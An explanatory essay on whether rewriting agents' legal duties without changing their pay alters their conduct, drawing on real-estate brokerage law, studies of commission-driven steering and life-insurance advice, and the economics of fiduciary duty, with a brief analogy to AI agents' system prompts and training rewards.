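# Whether changing an agent's legal duties without changing its incentives alters its behaviour

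## Duties, pay and the ways a change in one can be separated from the other

A home seller in Florida can hire a real-estate broker as a single agent, who represents only one side of a sale and owes that side loyalty. If the broker later finds a buyer who also wants help, the seller may sign a form headed "Consent to Transition to Transaction Broker". The broker then becomes a transaction broker, a neutral go-between who helps to complete the sale and owes loyalty to neither side. The Florida Senate's *Authorized brokerage relationships; presumption of transaction brokerage; required disclosures* (2025), the official text of the governing statute, contains the wording of the form, which does not mention the broker's commission. A broker who stood to earn 6 per cent of the price as a single agent still stands to earn 6 per cent after the change, unless the broker and seller renegotiate.

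Legislatures, regulators and courts change the legal duties of whole professions at once without changing how their members are paid. Florida now presumes that every broker is a transaction broker, and lawmakers elsewhere have rewritten the duties of financial advisers, trustees and company directors. If people behave the same way under the new duty, a legislature that wants fairer sales or better advice has to change the commission.

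### What an agent owes a principal

In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another person, the principal, under that person's control and with power to affect that person's legal position. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) takes this definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard American summary of the case law. Economists use both terms more loosely and count anyone who makes decisions for someone else as an agent, including a doctor choosing a drug for a patient.

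Most brokers work for a commission, a share of the sale price that the seller pays only if the house sells. Broker and seller therefore both want a sale, but they may prefer different offers. Brobeck (2019), in *The Agency Mess*, a paper for the Consumer Federation of America, gives the example of a seller who is offered $300,000 by a buyer with a separate agent and $290,000 by a buyer with whom the seller's own broker can deal directly. Brobeck puts the usual commission at 5 to 6 per cent, which two agents normally split. At 6 per cent and an even split, the seller's broker earns $9,000 from the better offer and the full $17,400 from the worse one. If the broker persuades the seller to take the worse offer, the broker earns $8,400 more and the seller receives $9,400 less after commission. A conflicted action is one that, like this, pays the agent more and serves the principal worse than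 an available alternative. An agent has a conflict of interest when such actions are open to it.

The traditional legal answer is the fiduciary duty, a duty to act loyally and carefully in the principal's interest, ahead of one's own. The Illinois General Assembly's *Duties of licensees representing clients* includes its usual parts. It requires brokers to promote the client's best interests over their own (loyalty), use reasonable skill (care), tell the client the material facts they know about the transaction (disclosure) and keep the client's secrets (confidentiality). The statute imposes these duties without removing the conflict created by brokers' pay. A broker who acts for a buyer seeks a low price for the client but earns more from a high one, and courts may not presume a breach from that arrangement alone.

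Dual agency, in which one broker or brokerage firm represents both buyer and seller in the same sale, is a third role between the loyal broker and the neutral one. Florida prohibits it, so the middle column below follows the Illinois rules, including the consent form in the Illinois General Assembly's *Dual agency*, while the outer columns follow Florida's.

| | Single agent | Dual agent | Transaction broker |
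|---|---|---|---|
| Represents | One side | Both sides, with written consent | Neither side as a fiduciary |
| Loyalty | Full | Divided between two clients; no advice to either on what price to offer or accept | None |
| Care | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclosure | Full, including known hidden defects | Known hidden defects, comparable sales, the buyer's finances | Known hidden facts that materially affect a home's value |
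| Confidentiality | Full | Each client's secrets and price limits | Limited: price limits, motives, financing terms and anything a party asks to keep private |

A broker who moves from the first column to the last keeps more duties than the word "neutral" suggests. The broker no longer owes the client loyalty, obedience to instructions or full disclosure, and owes less confidentiality, but must still be honest, take care and pass on every offer promptly. Hiding a rotten roof from a buyer is illegal in either role, so the change should not affect that behaviour. Any effect should appear in the choices that the duty of loyalty governed: which offer the broker recommends, how hard the broker bargains, and whom the broker brings to see the house.

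### When a conflicted action is worth taking

Whether an agent takes a conflicted action depends on what it brings in and what it may cost. The agent takes it when

*extra pay > pL + R + k*

where *p* is the chance that someone discovers the breach and proves it, *L* is the sanction that follows, *R* is the business that the agent loses through a damaged reputation, and *k* is the agent's own reluctance to break a duty, expressed in money.

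The product *pL* is the expected sanction, a concept from the economics of crime. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected benefit exceeds what the same time and effort would bring elsewhere. Multiplying *p* by *L* treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10,000 as equal to a certain loss of $1,000. Real offenders may not treat them as equal, and Becker reports a common view among people with experience of the courts that a change in the chance of conviction matters more than a change in the punishment. Other work covers the remaining two terms, reputation and conscience. *Misselling through Agents*, a theoretical study of firms that sell through advisers, lists damaged reputation, lawsuits and the loss of a licence among the harmful consequences of bad advice. Honda, Inderst and Ottaviani (2022), in *When Liability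 is Not Enough*, give the adviser in their model a single number for how much she cares whether the product suits the customer, which can come from legal liability or from her own professional ethics. Because both enter her calculation in the same way, an observer who sees only her recommendations cannot tell which one has changed.

The Florida Senate's *Discipline* (2024) allows the state's real-estate commission to fine a broker who breaches the duties in the table up to $5,000 for each offence, and to suspend the licence for up to ten years or revoke it. Courts can also take back the broker's pay. *Duties of a Real Estate Broker Under Florida Law*, by the law firm Lowndes, describes *Wallace v. Odham*, in which the court held that a broker should forfeit his 10 per cent commission because he had disparaged his own client to the school board that was considering buying the client's land.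 Suppose Brobeck's broker risks the maximum fine for one offence and his whole $17,400 commission, a total of $22,400. The expected sanction exceeds his $8,400 of extra pay only if the chance of being caught is above 37.5 per cent. If the chance is one in twenty, the expected sanction is $1,120, and concern for his reputation and reluctance to breach his duties would have to outweigh the other $7,280 to deter him.

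Actual penalties tend to fall well below the maximum. In Florida Realtors' *A Closer Look at FREC Discipline* (2026), a lawyer for the brokers' trade association reviews recent cases and notes that most do not end in revocation. The fines he lists range from $250, for paying an unlicensed person who had brought a buyer, to $2,000, for giving buyers a lockbox code. He chose the cases as illustrations, so they don't show the average penalty. Still, none involves a broker who steered a client towards a worse offer, which is hard to prove when the client never learns what the better offer might have been.

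Reputation has a similar weakness, because clients must recognise disloyalty before it can damage an agent's reputation. In a survey of about 1,000 American adults that Brobeck cites, 55 per cent said they did not understand the differences between the kinds of broker.

A change of duty leaves the left side of the inequality alone and can change behaviour only through the right side. It need not affect everyone. Suppose a new law lowers the right side from $9,000 to $7,000. A broker with $8,400 to gain held back under the old law but gives in under the new one. A broker with $2,000 to gain holds back under both, and one with $15,000 to gain gives in under both. The law's average effect depends on how many brokers have between $7,000 and $9,000 to gain, and a study that finds no effect may have covered a market with few such brokers.

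### Two readings of "without changing incentives"

On the narrow reading, only pay, here the commission, stays fixed. The chance of a successful lawsuit (*p*), the size of the sanction (*L*) and the agent's standing with clients may all change with the duty. On the broad reading, liability stays fixed as well, because a sanction is also an incentive. Testing whether a duty has any force of its own then means holding *p* and *L* constant and seeing whether behaviour still changes.

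Many changes of law qualify on the narrow reading and few on the broad one, because changing a duty usually also changes the right to sue. Denise and Robert Burchfield sued a Florida brokerage for breach of an implied fiduciary duty. In *Burchfield v. Realty Executives*, Judge Lawson (2007) held for the state's Fifth District Court of Appeal that the statute had replaced the old fiduciary duty with a narrower list, and that no claim for breach of the old duty remained against a transaction broker. The brokerage had never given the Burchfields the written notice of its limited role that the law then required. The court held that the state could discipline the brokerage for that omission, but that the omission did not revive the duty. So if Florida brokers became less loyal after the change, the fall in liability could explain it even if the duty's moral weight had no effect.

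Such a reform does not remove all liability. Lowndes also describes *Taylor v. Nicholson-Williams*, in which brokers steered a seller into a deal that left her property with a developer she had told them she would never sell to. The court found that the brokers had failed to deal "honestly and fairly", a duty that transaction brokers also owe, and left her free to recover their commission.

Some cases come closer to the broad reading. An oath with no penalty behind it changes at most *k*, and Honda and colleagues mention calls for a Hippocratic oath for financial professionals. A change of law also comes close where hardly anyone enforced the old duty, because the expected sanction was already near zero and could not fall much. Brobeck complains that state commissions rarely make enforcing agency law a priority, so parts of the real-estate market may be in this position, though the threat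 of a private lawsuit remains.

### Measuring the effect of a change in the law

Comparing conduct before and after a law is not enough, since conduct may have been changing anyway. The standard remedy is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that the law affected with the change in a group that it did not. Take two imaginary states, one of which makes its brokers neutral, and count the share of sales in which the same firm acts on both sides:

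| Share of sales within one firm | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that changed its law | 20% | 26% | +6 points |
| State that did not | 15% | 18% | +3 points |

The estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 6, and comparing the two states after the law would have given 8.

The states can start at different levels, but they must have parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (2022), a survey of the method, explains this as the assumption that the average outcomes of both groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had changed the law. No one can observe this directly, and whether it holds depends on the scale. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) notes that trends that are parallel in wages need not be parallel in the logarithm of wages. In the table,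 the second state's share grew by a fifth. If the first state's share had also grown by a fifth without the law, it would have reached 24 per cent, and the effect of the law would be 2 points instead of 3.

Anticipation is another common source of error. Brokers read about a bill months before it takes effect, and some adjust early. Suppose the first state's share was 18 per cent until the bill passed, and early movers had raised it to 20 per cent by the time the law began. The true effect is then 5 points, but the table shows 3. *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows more generally that the usual estimate equals the true effect minus the anticipation effect, provided the trends would have been parallel had the affected group never decided on the policy.

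Firms may also leave the market. If 20 of 100 advisers give conflicted advice half the time and the other 80 give it a tenth of the time, 18 per cent of all advice is conflicted. If a new duty leads ten of the worse group to quit, the figure drops to about 14 per cent, although no remaining adviser has changed. Clients may well be better off, but the duty has worked by selection, and researchers can distinguish this from a change in behaviour only by following the same advisers over time.

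The most important confounder for this subject is pay that changes along with the duty. In the model of Honda and colleagues, two companies sell rival products through one adviser, who earns a bonus for selling the same company's product twice. Let *b* be the bonus, *w* the adviser's concern for suitability and *q* the probability that the first company's product is the right one for the second customer. If the ordinary commissions are equal, an adviser who has already sold that product once will recommend it again whenever *q* exceeds ½ − *b*/(2*w*). If *b* is $100 and *w* is $1,000, this threshold is 45 per cent. Doubling her liability, so that *w* is $2,000, improves her advice by raising the threshold to 47.5 per cent. If the company then doubles the bonus, the threshold returns to 45 per cent. Honda and colleagues show that companies would choose to do this, and would do the same if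 ethics training had raised *w*. Although this result comes from a model, researchers who find no change in advice after a duty is made tougher need to check whether the bonus also changed.

Duties and pay seem easier to separate in real estate than in finance. The National Association of Realtors, the main American trade body, opposed neutral brokerage because it feared that clients would expect to pay less for it. In its own survey, 72 per cent of sellers thought that neutral brokers should earn lower commissions. Brobeck looked for evidence that neutral brokers ever earn less and found none.

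### The corresponding terms for AI systems

Desai and Riedl use "AI agent" to mean software that can act on its own to carry out a user's instructions. Such an agent earns no commission, but its training reward, model specification and system prompt all shape its conduct. The training reward is the score that training pushes an AI model to increase. A model specification, which some developers call a constitution, is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the company that deploys the model. That company can rewrite the prompt without retraining the model, so here too a written duty can change while the incentive that shaped the agent stays the same.

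## The view that pay decides what agents do

On this view, agents recommend whatever earns them the most commission, and a new duty changes little besides the forms that clients sign. This does not require agents to be unusually selfish. When clients cannot see a breach, the expected sanction and the risk to an agent's reputation are close to zero, so only conscience restrains agents from pursuing the reward that comes with every sale. Even conscience may not stop them from giving disloyal advice, because they can easily mistake much of it for good advice.

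### What a higher price is worth to each side

A seller's agent earns little from holding out for a higher price. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) starts from the usual 6 per cent commission, split evenly between the seller's and buyer's sides. About half of the seller's side's 3 per cent goes to the agent's firm, which leaves the agent about 1.5 per cent of the sale price. If waiting another week would raise the price of a house from $500,000 to $510,000, the agent would receive only about $150 of the extra $10,000.

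| | Sale at $500,000 | Sale at $510,000 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, after 6 per cent commission | $470,000 | $479,400 | $9,400 |
| Seller's agent, at 1.5 per cent | $7,500 | $7,650 | $150 |

The agent also bears much of the cost of keeping a house on the market, such as advertising, open houses and visits with buyers. Levitt and Syverson suppose that this costs $200 a week in money and time. An agent who waits a week for an offer $10,000 higher then loses $50, while the owner gains $9,400. The agent breaks even only if the extra week adds $13,333 to the price. Some agents keep a larger share of the commission, but that hardly alters the result. In a 2007 survey by the National Association of Realtors, the median agent kept 60 per cent of it, or 1.8 per cent of the price, which is $180 on the extra $10,000.

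A court would also struggle to fault advice to accept today's offer, since nobody sees the offer that would have come a week later.

### Agents selling their own homes

An agent who sells her own house keeps nearly all of any increase in the price, so she has a strong reason to hold out for more. Levitt and Syverson used such sales to estimate what clients lose. They took about 98,000 sales of single-family houses in 34 Chicago suburbs between 1992 and 2002 from the database in which local agents list homes for one another. The seller was an agent in 3,330 of these sales.

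Agents' own homes sold for more than their neighbours' on the same block, by about 18 per cent of the average price. Most of that gap reflected differences in the houses, since agents tended to own larger and newer ones. Levitt and Syverson controlled for size, age, amenities, the wording of the listing and the city block. With these controls, the gap fell to 3.7 per cent, or about $7,700 on the median house, and agents' homes stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

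The extra days on the market count against two other explanations for the higher price. If agents' own houses were nicer in ways no database records, or if agents worked harder to sell them, the houses should have sold faster as well as for more. Agents may also be more patient than their clients, but a client would have to discount future money at about 140 per cent a year to prefer the earlier sale. Some hidden difference between the houses may remain. When Levitt and Syverson compared agents' own homes with homes that the same agents sold for clients, the gap shrank to 2.9 per cent in price and 6.5 days on the market.

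The gap was also larger when clients knew less. It was 4.3 per cent on blocks with mixed house styles and 2.3 per cent on uniform blocks, where an owner can judge a price from the neighbours' sales. It fell from 4.9 per cent in 1992–1995 to 2.9 per cent in 2000–2002, as sale prices became available online.

These figures roughly show how small a reward can outweigh the duty of loyalty. An agent who sells a client's $208,000 house 9.5 days early saves about $270, at $200 a week, and gives up about $115 in commission. She gains about $155, while the client loses about $7,200 after commission. If self-serving advice explains the whole gap, then the law, her reputation and her conscience together did not outweigh $155. A sum that small also suggests that many agents do not regard a quick sale as disloyal, in which case the duty would not restrain them because they believe they are already fulfilling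 it.

### Buyers' agents and low commissions

More money is at stake when a buyer's agent chooses which houses to show. American sellers have traditionally set the pay of both agents, offering the buyer's agent a share of the price. On a $500,000 house, an offer of 2.5 per cent pays the buyer's side $12,500 and an offer of 2 per cent pays $10,000. If two houses at that price carry these different offers, the agent earns more by steering a client towards the one with the higher offer, and the client is unlikely to ask about a house she has never heard of.

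Barwick, Pathak and Wong (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Realtor Commission Puzzle*, looked for the effects of steering in 653,475 listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered the buyer's agent less than 2.5 per cent were 5 per cent less likely to sell and took 12 per cent longer to sell, though the commission had little effect on the price. This might be because the seller's own agent, who may also earn less on such homes, puts less work into them. To test this, Barwick and colleagues paired homes that the same agent had listed in the same year, for commissions within $500 of each other, but that offered buyers' agents different rates. The home with the lower offer was still less likely to sell. The result also held among different homes sold by the same owner, which makes it hard to attribute to unusually patient sellers.

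Steering can keep commissions high. In Barwick and colleagues' model, two owners with identical houses compete for one buyer, whose agent will show only one house. Each owner pays the same amount, *H*, to her own agent and to the buyer's agent. If one owner offers less than the other, the buyer's agent shows the other house, so both raise their offers until a sale is worth no more to them than keeping the house. If the sale price is *P* and the least an owner will accept after commissions is *V*, this happens when *P* − 2*H* = *V*, or *H* = (*P* − *V*)/2. If *P* is $500,000 and *V* is $470,000, each agent receives $15,000, or 3 per cent of the price. Real markets have many buyers and sellers, but the model helps to explain why an owner would pay thousands of dollars to someone who works for the other side. It also suggests that commissions need not fall when a legislature reduces agents'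 legal duties.

Slow sales are only indirect evidence of steering. In *Et Tu, Agent?*, Barry, Fried and Hatfield (2025) used more direct evidence by counting how often people viewed each house on Redfin, a public property website. Buyers' agents commonly send clients a selection of new listings, and clients often look them up on such sites. If agents leave out homes that offer them lower commissions, the pages for those homes should get fewer visits.

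Barry and colleagues collected 264,139 listings from more than thirty large American markets and counted the views each received in its first eight days on the site. They compared each commission with the going rate in its market (3 per cent in Austin and 2.5 per cent in Los Angeles, for example) and controlled for factors including price, location, size and the listing agent. Homes with commissions somewhat below the going rate received about 4 per cent fewer views. Those with commissions under 2 per cent received about 8 per cent fewer views, took 33 per cent longer to sell and, in a typical market, had a 75 per cent higher risk of not selling.

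Agents generate only part of Redfin's traffic, so the 8.2 per cent drop in views understates how often they passed over the lowest-paying homes. If agents and their clients account for a fifth of the traffic, which is an assumption, agents passed over these homes about 41 per cent of the time. If they account for two-fifths, the figure is half that. The lowest-paying homes are also rare, at about 1 per cent of listings, and their owners might be difficult to deal with, although the sales were completed as quickly as others once a buyer was found, which suggests otherwise. Fried had worked for REX, a brokerage whose recordings of agents the article also uses as evidence of steering, but he and his co-authors have published their data and code for others to check.

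These results are especially relevant to legal duties because industry groups have argued, in lawsuits and in public, that buyers' agents do not steer since doing so would breach their fiduciary duty. Barry and colleagues reply that a steered buyer seldom finds out, struggles to prove a loss if she does, and gains little from complaining. They know of no member of the National Association of Realtors who has been significantly disciplined for steering. In Canada, the broadcaster CBC uncovered steering and reported it to Ontario's regulator, which reminded agents that steering was illegal and referred the matter to the national trade association. The association replied that steering was outside its remit.

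Rules that leave the reward in place have done little better. Until recently, most listing services required sellers to offer the buyer's agent some commission, even if only a dollar. The service that covers Seattle dropped the requirement in October 2019. In data Barry and colleagues collected afterwards, more than 95 per cent of Seattle sellers still offered the going rate or more, and steering looked no different there from elsewhere. A 2024 legal settlement barred offers of commission from the shared listing databases, but sellers may still make them elsewhere, including on a brokerage's website. Barry and colleagues, whose data predate the settlement, expect steering to continue and become harder to study.

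### Life-insurance agents in India

Records of house sales rarely show what an agent said to a client. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent trained auditors posing as customers to Indian life-insurance agents and recorded the agents' advice. The auditors followed memorised scripts, asked each agent for a specific recommendation and did not know what the study was testing.

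The choice was mainly between term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole-life and endowment policies, which combine cover with savings and cost much more. Anagol and colleagues show that most customers would do better to buy term insurance and save the difference. One popular endowment policy cost a 35-year-old man 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years. Term insurance with the same initial cover cost 2,767 rupees a year for 25 years. A man who bought the term policy and put the difference into government savings certificates would end up with 50 per cent more than the endowment paid, and his family would have had better cover throughout.

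Agents, however, had a financial reason to recommend the endowment. At one seller, first-year commission could reach 35 per cent of the premium on whole-life plans and 25 per cent on term plans. At those maximum rates, an agent would earn about 8,800 rupees on the endowment premium above and about 700 on the term premium.

In the main experiment, auditors told some agents that they wanted affordable protection for their families, which made term insurance the suitable choice. Of those agents, 5 per cent recommended only term insurance and 74 per cent recommended only a whole-life policy.

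The agents did respond to what customers told them. When customers said they needed cheap cover, agents were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in their recommendation. When customers said they had heard term insurance was a good product, agents were 10 points more likely to include it, whether or not it suited the customer. But most agents who responded added a term policy to a whole-life one, which preserved the larger commission. A hint of competition also helped customers who needed term insurance but leaned towards whole-life. If they mentioned another agent instead of a friend, their recommendation was about 10 points more likely to include term insurance.

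During Anagol and colleagues' research, the Indian regulator changed a legal duty but left commissions alone. From 1 July 2010, agents had to tell customers what they earned on unit-linked policies, a kind of life insurance whose value depends on investments such as shares. The researchers compared visits just before and just after that date. Agents became much less likely to recommend unit-linked policies, but they turned to whole-life policies, which paid them even more and had no such disclosure requirement. The new duty changed agents' conduct only in that they sold a different product, and customers were no better off. A rule that covered every product would have left agents no exempt product to switch to.

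Pay was probably not the only cause of the bad advice. Anagol, Cole and Sarkar added a survey of agents to the published version of *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (2017) and attributed the poor advice partly to the agents' limited knowledge of the products. Some agents may have recommended whole-life policies because they believed the policies were good. But agents have little reason to learn about one product when their firm pays them several times as much to sell the other.

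### Best interests in Australia and the British commission ban

If pay decides what agents do, a government that wants better financial advice should change how advisers are paid. Anagol and colleagues note that Britain and Australia announced bans on commissions for independent financial advisers, to take effect in 2012. In 2009, India stopped mutual funds from collecting the entry charges that mainly financed brokers' commissions.

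Australia combined its ban with a new duty on advisers to act in their clients' best interests, but allowed some older commissions to continue. On new business the duty and the pay changed together, so either could have caused any improvement in advice. The older arrangements are a more useful test, because the duty changed while the commissions continued. In 2019 the Hayne Royal Commission, a public inquiry into misconduct in Australian finance, recommended ending those commissions too. This fits the view that a duty is not enough while the conflicted pay remains, although the recommendation does not measure how much the duty had achieved.

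Britain's ban directly changed how advisers were paid. If pay decides what agents do, British advisers should have moved away from the products that used to earn them most, even if their obligations had otherwise stayed the same.

A ban on commissions also has drawbacks, because commissions fund services that some clients need. Without them, advisers have to charge fees, and clients with modest savings may go without advice rather than pay. Anagol and colleagues quote an American journalist who wrote in 1906 that people had to be "clubbed" into buying life insurance, and that a company without agents did no business. They also cite theoretical work in which commissions give advisers a reason to find out which product suits each customer. A ban can therefore improve the advice people receive but reduce the number who receive any, and a fair evaluation has to consider both effects.

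### Why strong incentives do not prove weak duties

Every agent in the real-estate studies had a legal duty. Levitt and Syverson compare agents who keep 1.5 per cent of the price with agents who keep nearly all of it. Barwick and colleagues compare homes that pay buyers' agents more with homes that pay them less, as do Barry and colleagues. All three studies show that agents' conduct responds to pay under the same law, but they don't show whether changing the law alone would affect it.

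In the Chicago data, agents sold clients' houses for 3.7 per cent less than their own, but the data cannot show how large the gap would have been if agents had owed their clients nothing. The duty prevented more than half of the damage if the gap would otherwise have been 8 per cent, and none of it if the gap would have been 3.7 per cent anyway.

Agents do not steer clients away from every low-commission home. Most such homes in these studies still sold, and on the assumption used above, agents passed even the lowest-paying listings on to clients more often than not. Loyalty to clients could explain this restraint, but so could fear of losing a client who finds the house online. Barry and colleagues themselves write that existing loyalty rules presumably have some effect on agents' willingness to put clients first.

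There is weak evidence that pay does not explain everything either. Levitt and Syverson describe an earlier study in which the economists Munneke and Yavas compared ordinary agents with agents at RE/MAX, a brokerage whose agents pay a fixed fee and keep their whole commission. Munneke and Yavas found no difference in prices or in time on the market. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and RE/MAX tends to attract the most productive agents. Keeping the full 3 per cent would also raise an agent's reward for adding $10,000 to the sale price from $150 to only $300, compared with $9,400 for the owner.

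The Indian disclosure rule, by contrast, changed a duty without changing commissions. It shows that agents respond quickly to a new legal requirement. But disclosure is a narrow duty that is easy to check, and this rule applied to only one product. Agents may respond less to a duty of loyalty, which covers every recommendation and is much harder to verify.

### What should happen when the duty changes

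If a legislature turns single agents into transaction brokers on the same commission, the pay view predicts that sellers will sign a different form but get much the same service. Clients' homes should still sell for less than agents' own homes, by about the same margin. Buyers' agents should steer no more than they already do, and the share of sales in which one firm handles both sides should hardly change. Any decline in service should appear where the old duty had some force, for example where a seller knew the market well enough to recognise bad advice and complain.

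If pay decides what agents do, advisers given a new legal duty should keep longer files but make the same recommendations. They would write down why the high-commission product suits the client and go on selling it. If the duty covers only some products, sales should shift to the others, as they did in India. Cutting the commission on one product should reduce its sales even if the law on it doesn't change.

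The view would be hard to defend if brokers released from a duty of loyalty began to treat clients much worse while their commission stayed the same, or if advisers under a new duty gave up products that paid well and that they could still have sold without being caught. A small average effect would not refute the view, which allows that some agents had too little to gain to outweigh even a weak duty.

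## The view that a duty works when breaking it is costly

Some legal economists doubt that a legislature can change an agent's duty without changing its incentives. If a client can sue over a breach, a new duty changes what the agent expects to gain from a conflicted action, even when the commission stays the same. On this view, agents obey a duty when they would lose more than they gain by breaking it, so a legislature that rewrites the duty without changing that loss should expect no change in conduct.

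### A substitute for detailed instructions

People hire experts to do things they can't do themselves, so they have trouble writing the expert's instructions. A home seller cannot list every offer that might arrive and what the broker should do about each. Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, and Fischel, a law professor, argue in *Contract and Fiduciary Duty* (1993) that the duty of loyalty takes the place of the missing instructions. In a dispute, the court works out what the two sides would have agreed if bargaining had taken no time, effort or money, and holds the agent to that. They see a fiduciary duty as a contract term like any other, with no special moral content.

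In the article, Easterbrook and Fischel apply this reading to *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a case famous for its moral language. Salmon leased a hotel for twenty years and ran it with money from Meinhard, who took a share of the profits. Near the end of the lease, the landlord offered Salmon a much larger project, and Salmon accepted without telling Meinhard. Judge Cardozo, writing for a majority of four to three, held Salmon to "the punctilio of an honor the most sensitive". Despite this language, Easterbrook and Fischel think the judges disagreed about the terms of an unwritten bargain. Cardozo supposed that the landlord might have made the offer to both men if he had known about Meinhard, while the dissenters thought the two men had agreed to a venture that would end with the lease unless they renewed it on similar terms.

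In *An Economic Theory of Fiduciary Law*, Sitkoff (2014) explains why safeguards other than fiduciary duties fall short. Strict instructions waste the agent's expertise, and a client who lacks that expertise cannot supervise its use. Results can also mislead. A house, for example, may fail to sell because the agent was lazy, the owner set too high a price or the market slumped. Commission helps only a little, because the agent keeps a small share of any increase in the price. Fiduciary law instead lets the agent act freely and lets the client challenge the decision afterwards. Sitkoff writes that, moralising language aside, "the functional core of the fiduciary obligation is deterrence".

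### How large the threat has to be

Suppose that an adviser can earn an extra $5,000 by selling a client the worse of two products. The chance that the breach is proved is 2 per cent and the sanction is $100,000, so the expected sanction, *pL*, is 0.02 × $100,000 = $2,000. Her expected net gain is $3,000. She will sell the worse product unless avoiding the likely damage to her reputation and avoiding a breach of duty are together worth at least $3,000 to her.

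Leaving those two aside, the duty begins to affect the adviser's choice when *pL* reaches $5,000. That could happen if the chance of a proved breach rose from 2 to 5 per cent, if the sanction rose from $100,000 to $250,000, or if both rose by less, for example to 4 per cent and $125,000. Raising the sanction by half, to $150,000, would look severe but would still leave this adviser $2,000 ahead, so her advice would not change.

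Ordinary damages fall far short of what is needed. If the worse product costs the client $8,000 and she can recover only that sum, the expected sanction is $160. Fiduciary law adds a second remedy, disgorgement, which makes the agent hand over the profit from the breach. In *Fiduciary duties*, an entry in a dictionary of law and economics, Frankel notes that agents owe these profits even if the client lost nothing. Disgorgement therefore stops an agent from compensating the client and keeping the remaining profit. Sitkoff adds that it gives the agent a reason to disclose a profitable opportunity and negotiate a share of it.

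But an agent who gives up only what she gained, and only when she is caught, still profits on average. A 2 per cent chance of losing $5,000 is an expected cost of $100. Easterbrook and Fischel discuss an answer from two other legal scholars, Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman, which is to set a higher penalty when the chance of being caught is lower. A thief who steals $100 at a time and is caught once in three times must owe at least $300 when caught, or theft will be profitable. By the same calculation, the adviser must owe at least $5,000 ÷ 0.02 = $250,000. Sitkoff sees punitive damages, which American courts can now award for the worst breaches, as a step in this direction.

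Courts can also make breaches easier to prove. Cooter and Freedman argue that fiduciary law does this by treating the appearance of disloyalty as disloyalty. A client then has to show that the agent had a forbidden conflict, but not that it distorted the advice.

Easterbrook and Fischel are not fully convinced that the law follows this logic. Many relationships that lawyers call fiduciary carry weak sanctions, and courts sometimes let a disloyal agent keep reasonable pay for the work. In *SEC v. MacDonald*, a man bought shares in his own company before good news came out and sold them more than a year later at about twice the price. The court ordered him to give up only the gain up to the point when the market had absorbed the news. Easterbrook and Fischel also warn that very heavy sanctions would deter agents from deals that benefit everyone.

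### How a change of duty alters *p* and *L*

For a breach to cost the agent anything, the client must notice it, make a claim and win. If 20 per cent of clients notice, a quarter of those make a claim and 40 per cent of claims succeed, then *p* is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40, or 2 per cent. The table shows the same adviser under three hypothetical changes, each added to the one before.

| | *p* | *L* for the adviser | *pL* |
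|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 2% | $100,000 | $2,000 |
| The adviser must prove that the sale was fair, and 80% of claims succeed | 4% | $100,000 | $4,000 |
| The adviser must also disclose her extra pay, and 40% of clients notice | 8% | $100,000 | $8,000 |
| Insurance then covers nine-tenths of the sanction | 8% | $10,000 | $800 |

Shifting the burden of proof doubles the threat but does not deter her from earning the extra $5,000. Adding disclosure deters her until the insurance policy removes most of the cost.

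A strict duty that clients can rarely enforce may deter less than a looser one that they can enforce. Facciolo (2014), in *Do I Have a Bridge for You*, describes how the United States Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into the Investment Advisers Act, the federal law on paid investment advice, but held that clients may use the Act only to void their contract with the adviser, not to claim damages. That left enforcement to state regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which by its own 2011 figures examined a typical adviser about once in eleven years. Clients can sometimes sue on other grounds, as in *Burdett v. Miller*, which Sitkoff describes. The court in that case imposed fiduciary duties on an investment adviser because he had presented himself as expert and trustworthy and the client had relied on him.

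The burden of proof can also shift in the agent's favour. Illinois courts may not presume disloyalty from the commission a buyer's broker receives, so the client must find other evidence.

Contracts can then remove some of the duties and remedies that the law provides. Facciolo shows that clients who give informed consent can waive most fiduciary duties, although courts are unlikely to enforce a sweeping release signed in advance. Other clauses cap what the client can recover. The Vermont Office of Professional Regulation's *2024 Regulatory Review Real Estate Commission* (2024) recommends banning such clauses from brokerage contracts. A $10,000 cap would reduce the expected sanction in the first row of the table from $2,000 to $200 without changing the duty.

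Arbitration, in which a private panel replaces the court, could strengthen or weaken deterrence. It may be cheap enough to encourage claims, but private decisions do little to warn other clients. Arbitration doesn't always protect agents. The National Association of Realtors' *Legal Pulse Newsletter* for 2018 describes a panel that held a seller and the seller's agent liable for a misleading disclosure statement and awarded $50,000 to the buyers, whose house had bad plumbing.

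If a brokerage firm has to pay for its agents' breaches, each agent has less to lose, but the firm has a reason to watch them, which raises *p*. American brokerages mostly avoid this liability. The newsletter reports that they won the vast majority of such claims in 2018, chiefly because courts treated the agents as independent contractors whose work the firm did not control. The agent then faces the claim alone and may be unable to pay it. An uninsured agent with $30,000 in assets can lose at most $30,000 of a $100,000 award, and a 2 per cent chance of that loss is an expected cost of $600.

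### How often real-estate brokers pay for a breach

State commissions discipline brokers, and Brobeck (2021), in *State Real Estate Commissions*, collected their figures where he could find them.

| State and financial year | Complaints or investigations | Disciplinary actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2019–20 | 3,767 | 277 | 7.4% |
| Georgia, 2020 | 1,682 | 116 | 6.9% |
| Montana, 2019 | 73 | 4 | 5.5% |
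| North Carolina, 2019 | 1,409 | 111 | 7.9% |

In Florida, two-thirds of complaints failed at the first stage, leaving 1,249 legally sufficient ones. Officials found probable cause in only 299 of these. The reasons are unknown because the commission does not publish details of complaints it dismisses. Many may have been groundless, and some came from other brokers or the commission's own inquiries.

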